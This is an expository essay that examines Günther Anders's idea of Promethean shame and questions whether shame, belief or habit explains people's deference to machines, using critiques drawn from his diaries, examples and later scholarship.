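# Promethean shame and human deference to machines

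## Günther Anders and his 1956 essay

Promethean shame is the philosopher Günther Anders's name for the shame he believed people feel before the humiliatingly high quality of the things they have made. The name refers to Prometheus, the Titan in Greek myth who stole fire from the gods and gave it to humans. Anders set out the idea in his 1956 essay "On Promethean Shame". He argued that people are ashamed, at bottom, of having been born instead of manufactured, and not just of being slow or clumsy beside a machine. He thought this shame shows in people's behavior, especially in their readiness to hand decisions to machines.

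People sometimes defer to a machine even when it is plainly wrong. It is harder to say whether shame plays a part, and the answer depends on what Anders claimed and how literally he meant it.

### Life and book

Anders (1902–1992) was born Günther Stern in Breslau, then a German city. His father was William Stern, a psychologist now remembered mainly for his work on the intelligence quotient. Anders took his doctorate in 1923 under Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, a school of philosophy that closely describes how things appear in experience (Schraube, *Anders, Günther*, 2005). He also studied with Martin Heidegger and Max Scheler. His first wife was the political thinker Hannah Arendt. After the Reichstag fire of February 1933 he fled to Paris, and three years later to the United States, where he spent fourteen years in exile and supported himself with odd jobs. He settled in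 Vienna in 1950. *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence* (Dawsey, 2026) describes him in his Vienna years as a fierce advocate of Holocaust remembrance and a staunch opponent of nuclear weapons, and Schraube counts him among the initiators of the anti-nuclear movement.

"On Promethean Shame" is the first of four essays in Anders's *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen*, published by C. H. Beck of Munich in 1956 with a subtitle that translates as "On the Soul in the Age of the Second Industrial Revolution". The others deal with radio and television, Samuel Beckett's play *Waiting for Godot*, and what Anders called blindness to the apocalypse, people's failure to take in the threat of the atomic bomb. Anders did not plan the essays as one work, and he told the philosopher Herbert Marcuse that the book was "cobbled together", in a letter that Pollman quotes in *On the Asynchronicity of Günther Anders*.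 Much of the book goes back to his exile in America. The shame essay opens with diary entries from California in 1942 about a companion's odd behaviour at an exhibition of machines, and Pollman links its pages on the assembly line to work that Anders had done himself.

Anders dedicated the book to his father, William Stern. In 1906 Stern had published the first volume of *Person und Sache* ("Person and Thing"), which tried to defend the idea of the person against a psychology that did without it. Anders respected the attempt but thought it had misidentified the cause. He wrote that persons are turned into things by the way people actually treat them, not by the way science treats them. The book's first essay reverses Stern's concern by describing a person who minds *not* being a thing.

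Anders's word for the objects of this shame is *Gerät*, or "device", which covers any manufactured apparatus from a light bulb to a computer. In his introduction he argued that each device needs others in order to work and creates a demand for more, until the whole system has settled most questions before anyone gets to choose. He therefore refused to call devices means, because a means serves an end that somebody has already freely chosen. At a conference somebody objected that people are free to switch off the television or never buy one. Anders replied that abstaining changes nothing, because the abstainer still has to live among people who know the world through the screen.

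That claim is about dependence and does not require shame, since a person may rely on devices all day simply because ordinary life no longer works without them. Anders had therefore already given one of the rival explanations for the conduct he later connected with shame, some twenty pages before the essay on that subject.

### The book in English

Most of this reached English readers late. In January 2015 Christopher John Müller, then at Cardiff University, wrote in the Critical Posthumanism Network's *We are born obsolete* that English-language scholars were only just beginning to discover Anders. Müller's translation of the shame essay came out in 2016 as the core of his monograph *Prometheanism*, according to the author note in Modernism/modernity's *Christopher John Müller*. A few other parts of Anders's book had already appeared separately in English, including a version of the television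 essay, "The Phantom World of TV", decades earlier. The whole volume did not appear in English until almost a decade after Müller's translation. Fuchs, in *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology*, attributed Anders's obscurity to the lack of translations.

The University of Minnesota Press finally issued the whole volume in December 2025, as Progressive Geographies' *Günther Anders, The Obsolescence of the Human* (2025) had announced that spring. Müller translated it and co-edited it with Christian Dries. The English title is a compromise, since *Antiquiertheit* literally means "antiquatedness". Pollman thinks "obsolescence" suits readers who worry that AI will make their skills worthless, but points out that the German word has its own theme of being out of step with time. The difference matters a little for the argument, because an obsolete part has a replacement, while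 an antiquated person may only be behind.

The translation found readers with very different politics. RealClearBooks' *The Best Books of 2025* (2025) rated Anders's analysis above all current writing about artificial intelligence and recommended "Promethean shame" as a term for that debate. The religious conservative reviewer in Public Discourse (2026) called the book dazzling but concluded that Anders lacked a Christian metaphysics of the person. Dawsey, writing for socialists, objected that Anders traces the shame to mechanisation when he should be asking about capitalism. There has also been an online symposium, which includes the Political Theology Network's *On the Soul and Its Discontents*, and a podcast episode, Acid Horizon's *The Obsolescence of the Human*, in which Müller discusses Anders together with AI and nuclear weapons.

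### The gap and the shame

Some of these readers confuse two ideas that Anders kept separate. He called the daily widening distance between human beings and the world of their products *das prometheische Gefälle*. *Gefälle* means a slope or a drop, and English translations of the phrase include "Promethean gradient", "Promethean discrepancy" and "Promethean gap". He thought that human powers do not keep pace with one another. People can build a hydrogen bomb but cannot imagine what it would do. They can bomb hundreds of thousands to death but cannot mourn them or repent. Anders listed gaps between making and imagining, doing and feeling, knowledge and conscience, and "above all" between the manufactured device and the human body, which lags furthest behind. He credited Marxism with identifying one more gap, the lag of ideas behind economic conditions, but thought it had missed the rest.

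The gap is a mismatch between faculties that exists whether or not anybody notices it, whereas Promethean shame is a feeling people have about themselves. The people in whom the gap is widest may feel nothing, which is the point of the example about bombing without remorse.

Both the human lag behind machines and the shame about it appear in the body, which Anders called the most shamefaced straggler of the whole column. But the lag doesn't have to lead to shame. Someone who sees that machines have outrun him can decide that the machines are going too fast, and Anders took this possibility seriously. He declined to hold up the pace of production as an example for everything else to follow, and he suspected that keeping up might be impossible, so that trying would make people ill. A person feels shame only when he adopts the device's standard as his own and finds that he falls short of it.

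The shame is easy to confuse with the gap. Fuchs explains the gap as the confusion of creator and creation, a phrase Anders had used for the shame. Public Discourse names nuclear weapons as the main cause of the shame in Anders's day, and says it arises when people find themselves reduced to things. But the bomb is Anders's main example of the gap. He introduces the shame by writing about exhibition machines and computers, and the ashamed man he describes wishes he were a thing.

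### Exaggeration as a method

Anders did not say how many such people he thought there were, and his method explains why. He called his approach *Gelegenheitsphilosophie* ("occasional philosophy"), a cross between metaphysics and journalism that starts from some puzzling feature of the present. He also warned readers that parts of the book would seem exaggerated, and acknowledged that they were.

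Anders defended his exaggeration by arguing that some things escape the naked eye, and that an inquirer must either exaggerate them or give up on knowing them. He compared this to using a microscope or telescope. He thought changes in the human soul are of this kind because of the gap between products, which change quickly, and people, who change slowly. Many of the new traits therefore exist only in outline. Some attempts to adapt fail so completely that they never show directly, and an observer has to infer them from panic or other disturbed behaviour.

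Anders used the example of a bomber pilot whose story had appeared in the American press. The pilot had helped destroy cities without giving it much thought. After the war he tried to take in what he had done, but could not, and he withdrew to a monastery. A year later the papers quoted him as saying, "I still don't get it." Anders made this pilot the spokesman for the humanity of his time.

Anders exaggerated deliberately, describing people who were still changing as if they had already become what he saw them turning into. He conceded that this risked passing off caricatures as likenesses, but accepted the risk because an accurate description of people as they were would not show the direction in which they were changing. He added that the age itself exaggerated, through what he called, in English, "human engineering", which meant training or altering the human body to meet the demands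 of devices.

Anders was therefore describing where people were heading, not reporting survey findings. He cites no count when he writes that 99 per cent of his contemporaries had no hand in making the machines around them. A poll in which most people denied feeling any shame before their laptops would not refute him either. Public Discourse complains that he overstates his case at points. Anders would have agreed, and the objection succeeds only where what he overstates does not exist at all.

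The comparison with a microscope is too generous to Anders. A microscope enlarges something already on the slide, and a second observer can check it. Anders described goals that, as he admitted, people had often only half reached or not reached at all, so a closer look at 1956 cannot test his projection, but later evidence can. Seventy years on, machines do far more than his "computing machines" did. If the tendency was real, at least some people should feel the shame he described, and they should feel it more where machines outdo them more clearly. If nobody does, he was not exaggerating a real tendency.

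### Belief, feeling and conduct

Later research on people and machines describes conduct in more exact terms than Anders did. *Deference* means replacing one's own judgment with another's because it is the other's. *Reliance* means acting on a machine's output, whatever one thinks or feels about the machine. *Overreliance* means acting on a machine's output when it is wrong and one's own judgment or the available evidence would have led to a better decision. *Automation bias* is the tendency to use a machine's output instead of checking, which leads people to miss what the machine fails to detect and to follow its mistakes.

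A driver can rely on a satellite navigator, over-rely on it, show automation bias or defer to it, and none of these shows how she feels about it. She relies on it whenever she turns where it tells her to, and usually she is right to. If it directs her down a closed road and she drives past the barrier sign, she over-relies on it. If she never looks for signs because the navigator is on, she shows automation bias. If she has good reason to prefer another route but drops her own view because the navigator suggests a different one, she defers to it.

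Anders's argument combines a belief that the machine is better, a feeling of shame at not being like it, and the practice of letting it decide. His best-known example of letting a machine decide is a story about General Douglas MacArthur and a computer in the Korean War. Anders also distinguished the belief from the feeling. He described a stage at which people acknowledge that things are superior, and a further stage at which this attitude has become second nature and they hold it as a feeling rather than a judgment. A person can evidently reach the first stage without the second.

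Judging a machine superior, feeling ashamed before it and deferring to it can each occur without the other two. A chess player knows that the program on her phone would beat her, but she feels no shame and still chooses her own moves. A claims clerk approves whatever the software recommends because he has forty files to clear before lunch; he may think the software is poor, and he feels only tired. A translator is ashamed of being slower than a program, but he considers its translations worse than his and refuses to use it. The translator's case is awkward for Anders because shame makes people want to hide, and someone who wants to hide from a machine will not obviously let it make his decisions.

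So evidence about one of the three, whether shame, belief or conduct, does not establish the other two. An experiment in which people follow bad advice from a computer measures conduct. A survey that asks whether a doctor or a program would give the better diagnosis measures belief. Neither would detect shame. Even a person who feels shame, believes the machine is better and lets it decide may do so only because of the belief. If Anders is right about deference, shame must have an effect of its own, so that of two people who rate a machine equally highly, the more ashamed one should give up more of the decision.

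## The claim that people are ashamed of having been born

Anders's first evidence of the shame was the behaviour of one man. On 11 March 1942, Anders toured a technical exhibition that had just opened in California, in a guided group with a companion his diary calls T. He soon stopped looking at the machines and watched T. instead. Whenever one of the more complicated machines began to run, T. lowered his eyes and fell silent. He hid his hands behind his back, as if he were ashamed to have brought such heavy, clumsy, obsolete tools into such refined company. Anders then decided that "as if" was too cautious. He concluded that T. really was ashamed and looked on the machines as his ancestors had looked on people of higher rank.

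In the same entry, Anders turned from T.'s hands to his birth. T. treated the machines as a higher class of being. Somebody had designed them down to the last detail, whereas T. owed his existence to procreation and birth, an ancient process that nobody calculates. His clumsy hands were a result of that process, so Anders considered his origin the real blemish. He called it *natum esse*, Latin for "to have been born", and wrote that T. thought his birth low simply because it was a birth.

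The claim rests mainly on a comparison with social rank. A man who has risen into wealthy company may be ashamed of his table manners because they reveal who his parents were. If T. felt like that in front of the machines, he was ashamed of his hands because they showed that he had been born rather than made. But people are often ashamed of being clumsy without thinking about the cause. A bad dancer can wish he danced better without wishing he had been made instead of born. Nothing T. did shows which kind of shame he felt.

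T. did little during the tour except clasp his hands behind his back, as many visitors to exhibitions do. Toscano's *The Promethean Gap* traces the idea to comments a friend made while visiting a Californian factory, but in the diary T. says nothing on the tour and speaks only long afterwards. Anders took this silence as support for his reading, since ashamed people hide, and he allowed that T. might never put his disappointment into words. But T. would have been just as quiet if he had been bored, overawed or aware that Anders was staring at him, and Anders does not report asking him what was the matter.

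Anders also had most of his interpretation ready before T. lowered his eyes. In two articles published in French in the 1930s, he had described a being who finds that he did not bring himself into existence and inevitably feels what Historical Materialism calls a "shame of origin". Anders may still have been right about T., but the scene is more useful as an illustration of his theory than as evidence for it.

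### From pride in being self-made to shame at not being made

Anders knew that contempt for birth is much older than machinery. In a note he pointed out that religious traditions tend to free their founders from the blemish of an ordinary birth, and he saw the outrage at the theory that humans descend from other animals as a late expression of the same feeling. He thought the reason for the contempt had changed, and he explained how in his diary entry for 13 March.

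The self-made man of the nineteenth century refused to owe anything to others and was proud of having made himself. Anders found the philosophical version of this ambition in Johann Gottlieb Fichte, the German idealist who described an "I" that posits itself. The ambition was political, not a wish to have been manufactured. Nobles claimed privileges because of their high birth, and people of low birth had few rights, so a citizen who said he had made himself was rejecting birth as a basis for privileges or for limits on rights.

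According to Anders, Prometheus then won too completely. Confronted with his own works, he loses his pride and asks, "Who am I anyway?" He still wants to be a product, but for a different reason. The self-made man could not bear the thought that somebody else had made him, whereas T. could not bear the thought of not having been made at all. On this account, T. would be content to be someone else's product.

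Anders called this a new form of an old error, the "confusion of maker and made". He took the idea from Augustine's *Confessions*, where the error is to worship part of creation instead of its creator. T. likewise ranked the machines above their maker. Anders argued that T. was himself the maker, so he gave the machines honour he owed to himself and was guilty of self-degradation. Anders added a legend from Molussia, a country he had invented for his fables. In it, the god Bamba made the mountains, felt ashamed before them because he was not a mountain himself, and has been invisible ever since.

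### A body that nobody can revise

Anders wrote that a complete list of human shortcomings would be as long as the list of the virtues of every possible device, so he picked two. The first is that the body has a fixed form. He had read in a book by the journalist Robert Jungk about an American air force instructor who told his cadets that man, as nature had produced him, was a "faulty construction" for the tasks ahead.

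Anders called this attitude desertion to the camp of the devices. Nobody constructed the human body, so a person can call it badly constructed only if he judges it as he would an engine. Anders took the image of the deserter from recent politics. Over the previous twenty-five years, he had seen people adopt first the standards and then the feelings of those who threatened them, while believing they did so freely. T. had reached the second stage, and Anders wrote that he despised himself as the machines would have despised him if they had been able to.

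Anders readily conceded that machines beat people in strength, speed and precision, and that human thinking compares badly with a computer's. But he took the instructor to mean that the air force needed men as parts for its machinery and that they did not fit. In his reading, raw material would have served better because a factory can shape it, while the human body already has a shape that is wrong for the purpose.

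Anders has the instructor argue that machines are adaptable and living people are rigid, the reverse of what most people would assume. Engineers rebuild the world of products every day, while the man who builds rockets has much the same body as a cave dweller. Icarus fell because the wax in his wings melted, but today his body would fail before his wings did. Man has become "the saboteur of his own achievements" merely by having a body. He sends up instruments in rockets and satellites to observe what he would have liked to see for himself. He then needs more devices to manage those instruments, and each addition leaves him further behind.

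This reversed Anders's earlier philosophy. In 1930 he had defined human beings as free and undetermined, in contrast to animals. He now thought he had chosen the wrong contrast, because people live among light-bulb factories and radio sets rather than bees, crabs and chimpanzees. That is a fair reason for people to compare themselves with devices, but not for them to feel ashamed when they do.

Senior officers did talk as the instructor had. Anders cites General Thomas Power, head of the air force's research command, who had to explain why a hydrogen bomb had landed six kilometres off target in May 1956. The pilot had failed to operate a lever, and Power answered that such things can happen when dealing with human beings. Anders took him to imply that people are not fit to handle so perfect a device, rather than to be offering the old excuse that to err is human, though the words could mean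 either.

General Thomas D. White, the chief of staff of the US Air Force, gave a fuller statement two years after Anders's book. He wrote in the Air University Quarterly Review (1958) that man's "basic design" did not lend itself to engineering change. He called man "a sea-level, low-speed, one-g, 12-hour animal" and the weakest link in aerospace development. In Anders's terms, White had deserted. Yet he also argued that people must go into space, because even the most sophisticated computer could not replace human judgment on the spot. White had an interest in promoting the Air Force, and one article is weak evidence of what he felt. But it shows that a man could consider his own body poorly engineered and still want humans to make the decisions.

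### Human engineering

Anders thought people dreamed of belonging completely to their machines. In one of his Molussian hymns, part of which appears in English in the Hannah Arendt Center's *Martin Heidegger and Günther Anders on Technology* (2019), the singers imagine themselves fitted together like metal bars, "As prosthesis to prosthesis", with the flaw gone and the shame forgotten. Since nobody can belong to machines so completely, he thought, people turn to human engineering to improve the bodies they have.

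Anders described it as a procedure in which the trainee finds the point at which some condition is only just bearable, practises there until it becomes a habit, then moves the limit a little further and begins again. If an aircraft will expose its crew to ice, thin air or violent acceleration, engineers build an icing plant, a low-pressure chamber or a centrifuge in which the crew can get used to it. Anders insisted that the experimenters were looking for places where nature had left the body unfinished and they could still adapt it to the device, rather than studying what the body is like.

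Anders thought this changed morality as well. Teachers of an earlier generation had held that it was wrong to waste a person's talents. Now people felt the same way about machines, and believed that a device should be allowed to do whatever it could do. He thought some of the anger at protests against the hydrogen bomb came from indignation that anyone would want to stop such a capable device from being developed.

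Anders compared the experiments to the initiation rites by which clans admit the young to adulthood. The candidates come out proud of having left childhood behind, but in the experiments the devices count as the adults, and leaving childhood behind means leaving being human behind. The charge that this is dehumanising does not trouble the trainee. He thinks that what becomes of him as a human being is not his job, and he supposes that some other department is looking into it. Anders likened him to a patient who does not ask how ill he is, or even whether he is dying, because that is the doctor's business.

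The patient is an awkward example for Anders. He gives up a question about his own life, which is close to the conduct that Anders later blamed on shame, but the explanation is only that he is used to leaving things to specialists.

#### Arrogant and humble

Anders had trouble deciding whether a human engineer was presumptuous or modest, and concluded that the engineer was both. He made the point with a pun on the German words *Anmaßung* (presumption) and *Anmessung* (fitting something to measure), and called the attitude *hybride Demut*, or hubristic humility.

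Anders objected to people changing themselves for the sake of their devices and taking the devices as the model. Doing this is humble, because they give up being their own standard, but also arrogant, because they claim a power over human nature that nobody gave them. He did not object to people changing their bodies as such. Species change in nature, he pointed out, and the fact that something exists does not make it good.

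Anders explained this combination of arrogance and self-degradation by comparing it to suicide. Religions that forbid suicide accuse the person of disposing of himself in a way that only God may, not of wanting to be a god. But suicide only brings forward a death that was coming anyway, whereas human engineers invent an injury that no god or fate had in store for them. Anders imagined a theologian of the year 2000 writing that man had made himself a master only in order to become a slave in a new way. Toscano thinks this "arrogant self-degradation" fits much modern art and politics, where fantasies of mastery and submission often appear together.

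The argument therefore depends on whose sake the change is for, and it is not clear that the pilots change themselves for the sake of the machine. A pilot who endures the centrifuge wants to fly the aircraft and stay conscious. A mountaineer who sleeps at altitude before a climb treats his body in much the same way, with no device in mind. American engineers of the period also used the phrase "human engineering" for the opposite task of designing cockpits and controls to suit their users. Anders granted that the trainee might hope to reduce his other miseries, but replied that only the fact matters, not his reasons. That reply may work as a criticism of the practice, but it does not show that the trainee is ashamed, because finding out what people feel requires considering what they think they are doing.

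Later readers have applied the idea widely. The Hannah Arendt Center essay treats Anders as a darker forerunner of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who looks forward to humans merging with digital technology. Kurzweil's wish resembles the one Anders described, but somebody who wants a better body to live longer is changing himself for his own sake. The Political Theology Network holds that social media now carry out human engineering on a large scale. That stretches the term a long way, since habitually checking a phone does not extend any of the body's limits.

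### The patient who wanted a spare

The second inferiority is that people are perishable and each exists in only one copy. Anders held that people are shorter-lived than their products. He granted that individual products wear out too, and that manufacturers may limit how long a bulb lasts so that they can sell the next one. But when a bulb burns out, somebody can replace it with one of thousands made to the same design, and for all practical purposes the old bulb is back. Anders called this "industrial reincarnation". It works as long as the firm keeps making the model and the customer can pay.

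Anders's best example is the Nazi book burning of 1933. The fire at the library of Alexandria destroyed the books for good, but in 1933 thousands of pages burned without a single text being lost, because hundreds or thousands of other copies existed. Anders imagined the originals dancing unseen around the fire and jeering at the crowd. People have no such originals. Nobody chose a person's lifespan or worked it out in advance, and nobody can supply another copy of that person.

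To prove that he meant shame literally, Anders told a story about a dying man he had visited in a Californian hospital some ten years earlier. When Anders asked how he was, the man made a gesture that seemed to take in the whole human race and muttered that none of us amounted to much. "Can they preserve us?" he asked, meaning could the doctors preserve people as one preserves fruit. Anders said no. "And spare men they haven't got either," the man went on. There were spares for everything else, such as tyres and bulbs. His last words were "Isn't it a shame?"

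In English, "Isn't it a shame?" means "Isn't it a pity?" and can be said about the weather. Anders quoted the words in English but treated them as a confession of disgrace, so the story meant to settle whether the shame is real rests partly on an idiom. The rest of what the man said could well be a grim joke, which dying people do make. Anders was at the bedside holding his hand and may have seen more than he wrote down, but the words he recorded express regret at dying, in terms the man drew from his knowledge of tyres.

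Anders raised the objection that people are already interchangeable, since millions eat the same food and do the same work. He agreed that they are interchangeable to a firm or an army. But if another man takes over my job and says "I am I", as I did, he will be talking about himself, so only my work continues. Humanists had always praised each person as irreplaceable, but Anders's patient felt this as a defect, a feeling Anders called the "malaise of uniqueness".

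Anders admitted that this malaise is very closely connected with the fear of death. This weakens his argument considerably, because the fear of death explains the patient's malaise without any reference to light bulbs. The comparison with bulbs is also uneven. A substitute bulb is a different bulb, just as Anders says a substitute worker is a different worker, so the first bulb has not survived. Nobody minds, because a bulb has no self to lose, and so it has no immortality that a person could sensibly envy.

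### Photographs as spare copies

Anders thought that people tried to escape their fixed bodies through human engineering and their uniqueness through photography. He coined the word *Ikonomanie*, "iconomania", for the craze for images, and ranked it above every other addiction of the age. He wrote that a visitor from another planet might think the human world existed mainly to supply material for pictures, and would find that everybody owned several copies of himself and his family.

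A photograph gives a person something like the existence of a mass product. Film stars achieve this most fully, and Anders thought that people worship them for having made their way into the world of goods. He saw no basic difference between an actress in thousands of prints and a brand of nail varnish on thousands of shelves. The actress even has the same kind of permanence as the varnish, because her pictures stay young, while her own ageing becomes a private matter that she had better hide.

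Anders called the craze for images "overwhelming" evidence that the malaise was widespread. Watching tourists with their phones makes this seem plausible, but the number of pictures people take does not show why they take them. People take pictures to remember a holiday, show a grandmother the baby, or look attractive. Anders himself described the wish for spare copies as only one of the most important reasons. And many people who show strangers pictures of themselves seem to want to be noticed as individuals, which is hard to reconcile with disliking being unique.

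Anders was more careful about the wish than about the evidence. He noted that photographs give only second-hand satisfaction, because they are mere copies, while every bulb in a series is a real bulb. He also declined to say that people positively want to be mass products, only that they want to be rid of the thought that they exist only once. To claim that everybody shares the patient's wish for spares would be "at least a 'philosophical exaggeration'". On this account, most people would prefer not to die but do not long to be manufactured, and pictures are a compromise that lets them remain themselves.

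### "We made them ourselves"

When Anders read his diary entries aloud, his listeners objected that they had never seen anybody ashamed in front of a machine. He replied that shame hides itself. They also objected that the idea was absurd, because human beings made these devices and the natural attitude towards them is pride.

Anders asked who "we" were. He argued that a few researchers, inventors and experts might say "we" made the machines, but the other 99 per cent had not, and the machines were alien to them. Even factory workers could not be proud of the product, because each performed only one small operation and the finished article showed no trace of their individual work. Most people simply found the products there, as goods in shop windows that reminded them of what they could not afford. A man seeing a computer at work for the first time shakes his head and whispers, "My God, what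 it can do!", half afraid and half ashamed, rather than exclaiming at how clever we are.

Anders was right that "we" hides a division of labour. But he wrongly assumed that people can take pride only in work that bears their own traces. Football supporters are proud of goals they did not score, and millions of people who had never worked on a rocket were proud when astronauts landed on the Moon. People who feel no pride in a product need not feel ashamed of themselves either. By Anders's own description, most people regard products as things to buy, which sounds more like indifference or desire than shame.

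Anders's reply also damages the rest of his argument. He had said that T. owed himself the honour he gave the machines, because T. was their maker. If T. belonged to the 99 per cent, he had made none of them and owed himself no such honour. Anders could answer that T. stood there as a member of the species that makes machines, and he says elsewhere that his subject is how "we" feel inferior to our products although we produce them. But he had just refused to let his critics use that same "we", and if it is too vague to support pride, it is also too vague to support shame about one's own creations.

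The plainer claim that people may feel small beside machines, whoever made them, remains. It is easier to believe, but it loses the paradox of creators who defer to their own creation and has little to do with Prometheus.

### Ashamed of not being a thing

The listeners' other complaint was that Anders had discovered nothing new. Critics had been saying for decades that modern society turns people into things. The best-known version came from the Hungarian Marxist Georg Lukács, who called the process reification. Dawsey writes that Anders defended his own idea as an extension of Lukács's theory.

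Anders replied that T. had the opposite trouble, because he minded not having become a thing. Anders had first considered calling the feeling *Dingscham*, "thing-shame", but dropped the name because it suggested the wrong complaint. A worker who protests that the factory treats him as a cog still has a standard of his own and can strike for it, but one who is sorry not to be a better cog no longer has a standard on which to base a protest. Toscano also thinks this is where Anders breaks with the usual theories of alienation.

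The distinction is sound and is the best part of the reply, but it is unclear whether it describes many people. Dawsey is uneasy about Anders's picture of workers who long to overcome their physical limits to meet the demands of production. A worker who wishes she were as fast as the machine may only want to keep her job, which is an excellent reason for the wish. She might stop wishing it if her wages rose or the line slowed down.

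Anders's main example of people who want to be things, women's make-up, has aged worst of all. "Girls", he wrote, would not dream of going out without it, and felt presentable only once they had turned themselves as far as possible into finished goods. Their nails were fit for the office, or even the kitchen, only when they had the same dead polish as the appliances their fingers would touch. He claimed that an undressed body no longer counted as naked if its owner had worked on it enough.

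Anders anticipated the objection that make-up is adornment. He replied that adornment brings out the beauty of a living body, while make-up gives the body the beauty of a manufactured object. He offers no way of telling whether a woman's painted nails are adornment or make-up in this sense, and he quotes no woman on the subject. Egyptians painted their eyes thousands of years before there were kitchen appliances to imitate. Public Discourse makes the simpler point that somebody who wants to look attractive to a person she loves is not turning herself into a trinket for sale. It is also odd that Anders chose young women as his examples of people willing to become things, while his examples involving men concern centrifuges and the Korean War.

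He also claimed that the attitude was new, and that nobody since the end of idol worship had humbled himself like this before things he had made. Toscano gives two earlier examples. In 1911 the Italian Futurist poet Filippo Tommaso Marinetti announced that man and motor would fuse, and predicted that the best pilots would grow an organ like a ship's prow out of the breastbone. In the 1920s the Soviet film director Dziga Vertov argued that people cannot improve the human eye but can go on perfecting the camera for ever, which is almost exactly the complaint the air force instructor made a generation later.

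Toscano suggests that Promethean shame drove both Marinetti and Vertov. If so, the shame is older than Anders thought, which would not weaken his argument much. The greater difficulty is that neither man sounds ashamed. Marinetti boasts, and behind the boasting Toscano finds the anxieties of an artist who felt dwarfed by the crowds and trams of Milan, which may be a kind of shame. Vertov is harder to describe as ashamed. He thought the camera saw more and better than he did, wanted to free it from copying the eye, and was delighted with it.

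## Whether a person can feel shame before a machine

Near the end of his essay, Anders raised the objection he thought most serious. Real shame, his critic said, is always felt before a higher power whose gaze we fear. On this view, a device cannot see a human blemish, let alone condemn it, so a man who feels ashamed in front of one is deluded, and "shame" is only a metaphor. The critic would accept that machines put people to shame, but not that people are actually ashamed.

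English, like German, distinguishes being put to shame from being ashamed. Suppose a translator has set aside a week for a long report. Out of curiosity, she gives the text to a language model, which produces a good translation in a minute. She is alone, nobody will ever find out, and the model has no opinion of her. The model has put her to shame the way a good cook puts a bad one to shame. Whether she is also ashamed depends on what shame is.

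### Ashamed of what one cannot help

Anders replied with a general theory of shame, which he had first sketched in his French articles of the 1930s. He described shame as a failed attempt to identify with oneself. The ashamed person finds something in himself that he can neither accept as his own nor disown: "It's me, and yet it isn't me." He cannot settle the contradiction, so the shame turns into a lasting state of confusion.

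Shame needs both a blemish and an authority before whom the person is ashamed. Anders used the Latin word *coram*, "in the presence of", for this relation. He thought philosophers had neglected it because they concentrated on the mind pursuing an object, as in seeing or knowing, whereas an ashamed person is running away. The ashamed person wants the authority not to see him, and doesn't particularly care whether he sees it.

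Anders's example is a man with a hunched back who would like to regard the hump as something he merely has. But a person doesn't have a body the way he has a coat, so the man must also *be* the man with the hump. The authority before which he feels shame is a kind of tribunal that decides what people ought to be like. He sits on it himself and accepts its standard as fully as the straight-backed members do.

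Anders argued that people are ashamed precisely of what they cannot help. A moralist will tell a man ashamed of such a thing that he has no need to be, since he can't help it, but Anders answered that the man has been telling himself this all his life, to no effect. In Anders's account, people claim unlimited freedom and feel shame when they come up against something about themselves that they didn't choose, such as their body, sex or origin. He called all of this the "It", using the word more broadly than Freud did, and also an "ontic dowry", meaning whatever comes with existence whether one wants it or not. He thought that even a wrongdoer is ashamed less of the deed than of being the person who did it.

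On this theory, shame at having been born is an ordinary case, since nobody can help being born. If people could be ashamed only of their faults, T. would have had nothing to be ashamed of at the exhibition.

Anders was right that shame does not require fault. In *Self, Consciousness, and Shame*, the philosopher Zahavi (2012) points out that people can be ashamed of a disability, their parentage or the colour of their skin. He is criticising the view that shame goes with moral offences and embarrassment with bad manners. He also criticises the psychologist Michael Lewis, who defines shame as requiring that a person feel responsible for a failure. By that definition, the man with the hump would not count as ashamed unless he blamed himself for it.

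But people cannot help needing sleep or lacking wings either, and hardly anyone is ashamed of that. The man with the hump falls short of a standard that most people around him meet. Zahavi notes that someone who fails at a task is less likely to feel shame if nobody else can do it and nobody expects him to. The translator is in this position, because no human can translate a long report in a minute. She will be ashamed only if she has started comparing herself with the model instead of with other translators. Anders believed people were making this change, but his theory of shame does not show that they were.

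### The child who hides

Anders noticed that his definition did not fit one of the most familiar cases of shame, a small child who hides in his mother's skirts when a stranger asks his name. The child isn't ashamed of having a body or of belonging to a species, and he makes no claim to be a free individual.

Anders concluded that shame can also run in the opposite direction, with the "It" ashamed of being an "I". In his example, a child is simply part of his family until a stranger asks him a question. The question requires him to be somebody in particular, which he cannot yet manage, so he tries to retreat into the family, like a young kangaroo jumping into the pouch. Anders came to think that this was the more common and more basic kind of shame. He found it in the speaker facing a crowd, the foreigner abroad, the person in odd clothes, and the disobedient person caught in the act.

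The revision may make the theory too flexible. If a person can be ashamed both of being an individual and of not being one, almost any discomfort about oneself will fit. Many of these examples also look more like shyness or embarrassment than shame. A child who hides from a friendly stranger does not think badly of himself. Montes Sánchez (2015), in *Shame and the Internalized Other*, reports the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's observation that marked attention can embarrass people even when it is praise. Lewis thought embarrassment begins at about eighteen months and shame at about three years, because shame requires a child to measure himself against a standard. If he is right, the youngest of Anders's shy children are not ashamed. Other writers, however, find shame much earlier, and Max Scheler, one of Anders's teachers, thought an early form was present from birth.

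Anders needed the reversal for his argument about machines. He argued that a person who has become part of an apparatus is ashamed to find that he is still himself.

### Whether things look at people

Anders answered the objection that shame before a machine is only a metaphor by denying that the words people use for their own feelings are ever merely metaphorical. A patient who complains of a dull pain, he argued, has not borrowed the word from knives, because people understand what "dull" means before they apply it to blades, sounds or pains. The patient recognises his pain in the word, which is enough to justify using it, and a doctor would be ridiculous to dismiss the complaint as unscientific.

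The argument about the dull pain is a good defence of people who describe their own feelings. If the translator tells a friend that she felt ashamed, the friend should not correct her vocabulary. But the argument does not support an observer who chooses the word for somebody else, as Anders did for T., who never said that he was ashamed.

Anders also denied that the world is eyeless. He claimed that people, before they start theorising, take it for granted that whatever they can see can also see them, though he did not himself believe that chairs and tables see. Readers understand at once when a poet writes that the moon looks kindly down, and Robinson Crusoe did not go about naked even when alone on his island. Anders invited readers to try keeping firmly in mind that their chair, desk and even mirror have never seen them, a thought he found so strange that he seemed to feel the air of another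 planet.

Anders rejected the idea that people reason, "Things can't see me, so I needn't be ashamed in front of them." He suggested that if they draw any inference, it is the reverse: "I am ashamed before what is superior to me, therefore it sees me." After finishing the book, he found that Walter Benjamin's essay on Baudelaire had already described this sense that things look back at us.

The backwards inference is psychologically plausible, but it begins only once a person is ashamed. It therefore can't explain how being outclassed leads to shame, which is what Anders needed to explain. A man who has just disgraced himself may feel that the whole street is staring at him, but his shame produces that feeling. The translator can know that the model is far better than she is at producing text quickly without any sense that it is looking at her. Crusoe is weak evidence too, since habit and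 the strong sun could explain why he wore clothes.

### The worker who misses his grip

In the last pages of the essay, Anders conceded that T.'s visit to the exhibition might well have made readers suspect that the shame was a metaphor, since someone who only looks at machines compares himself with them "academically". Shame really breaks out, he argued, when people have to operate machines and fail.

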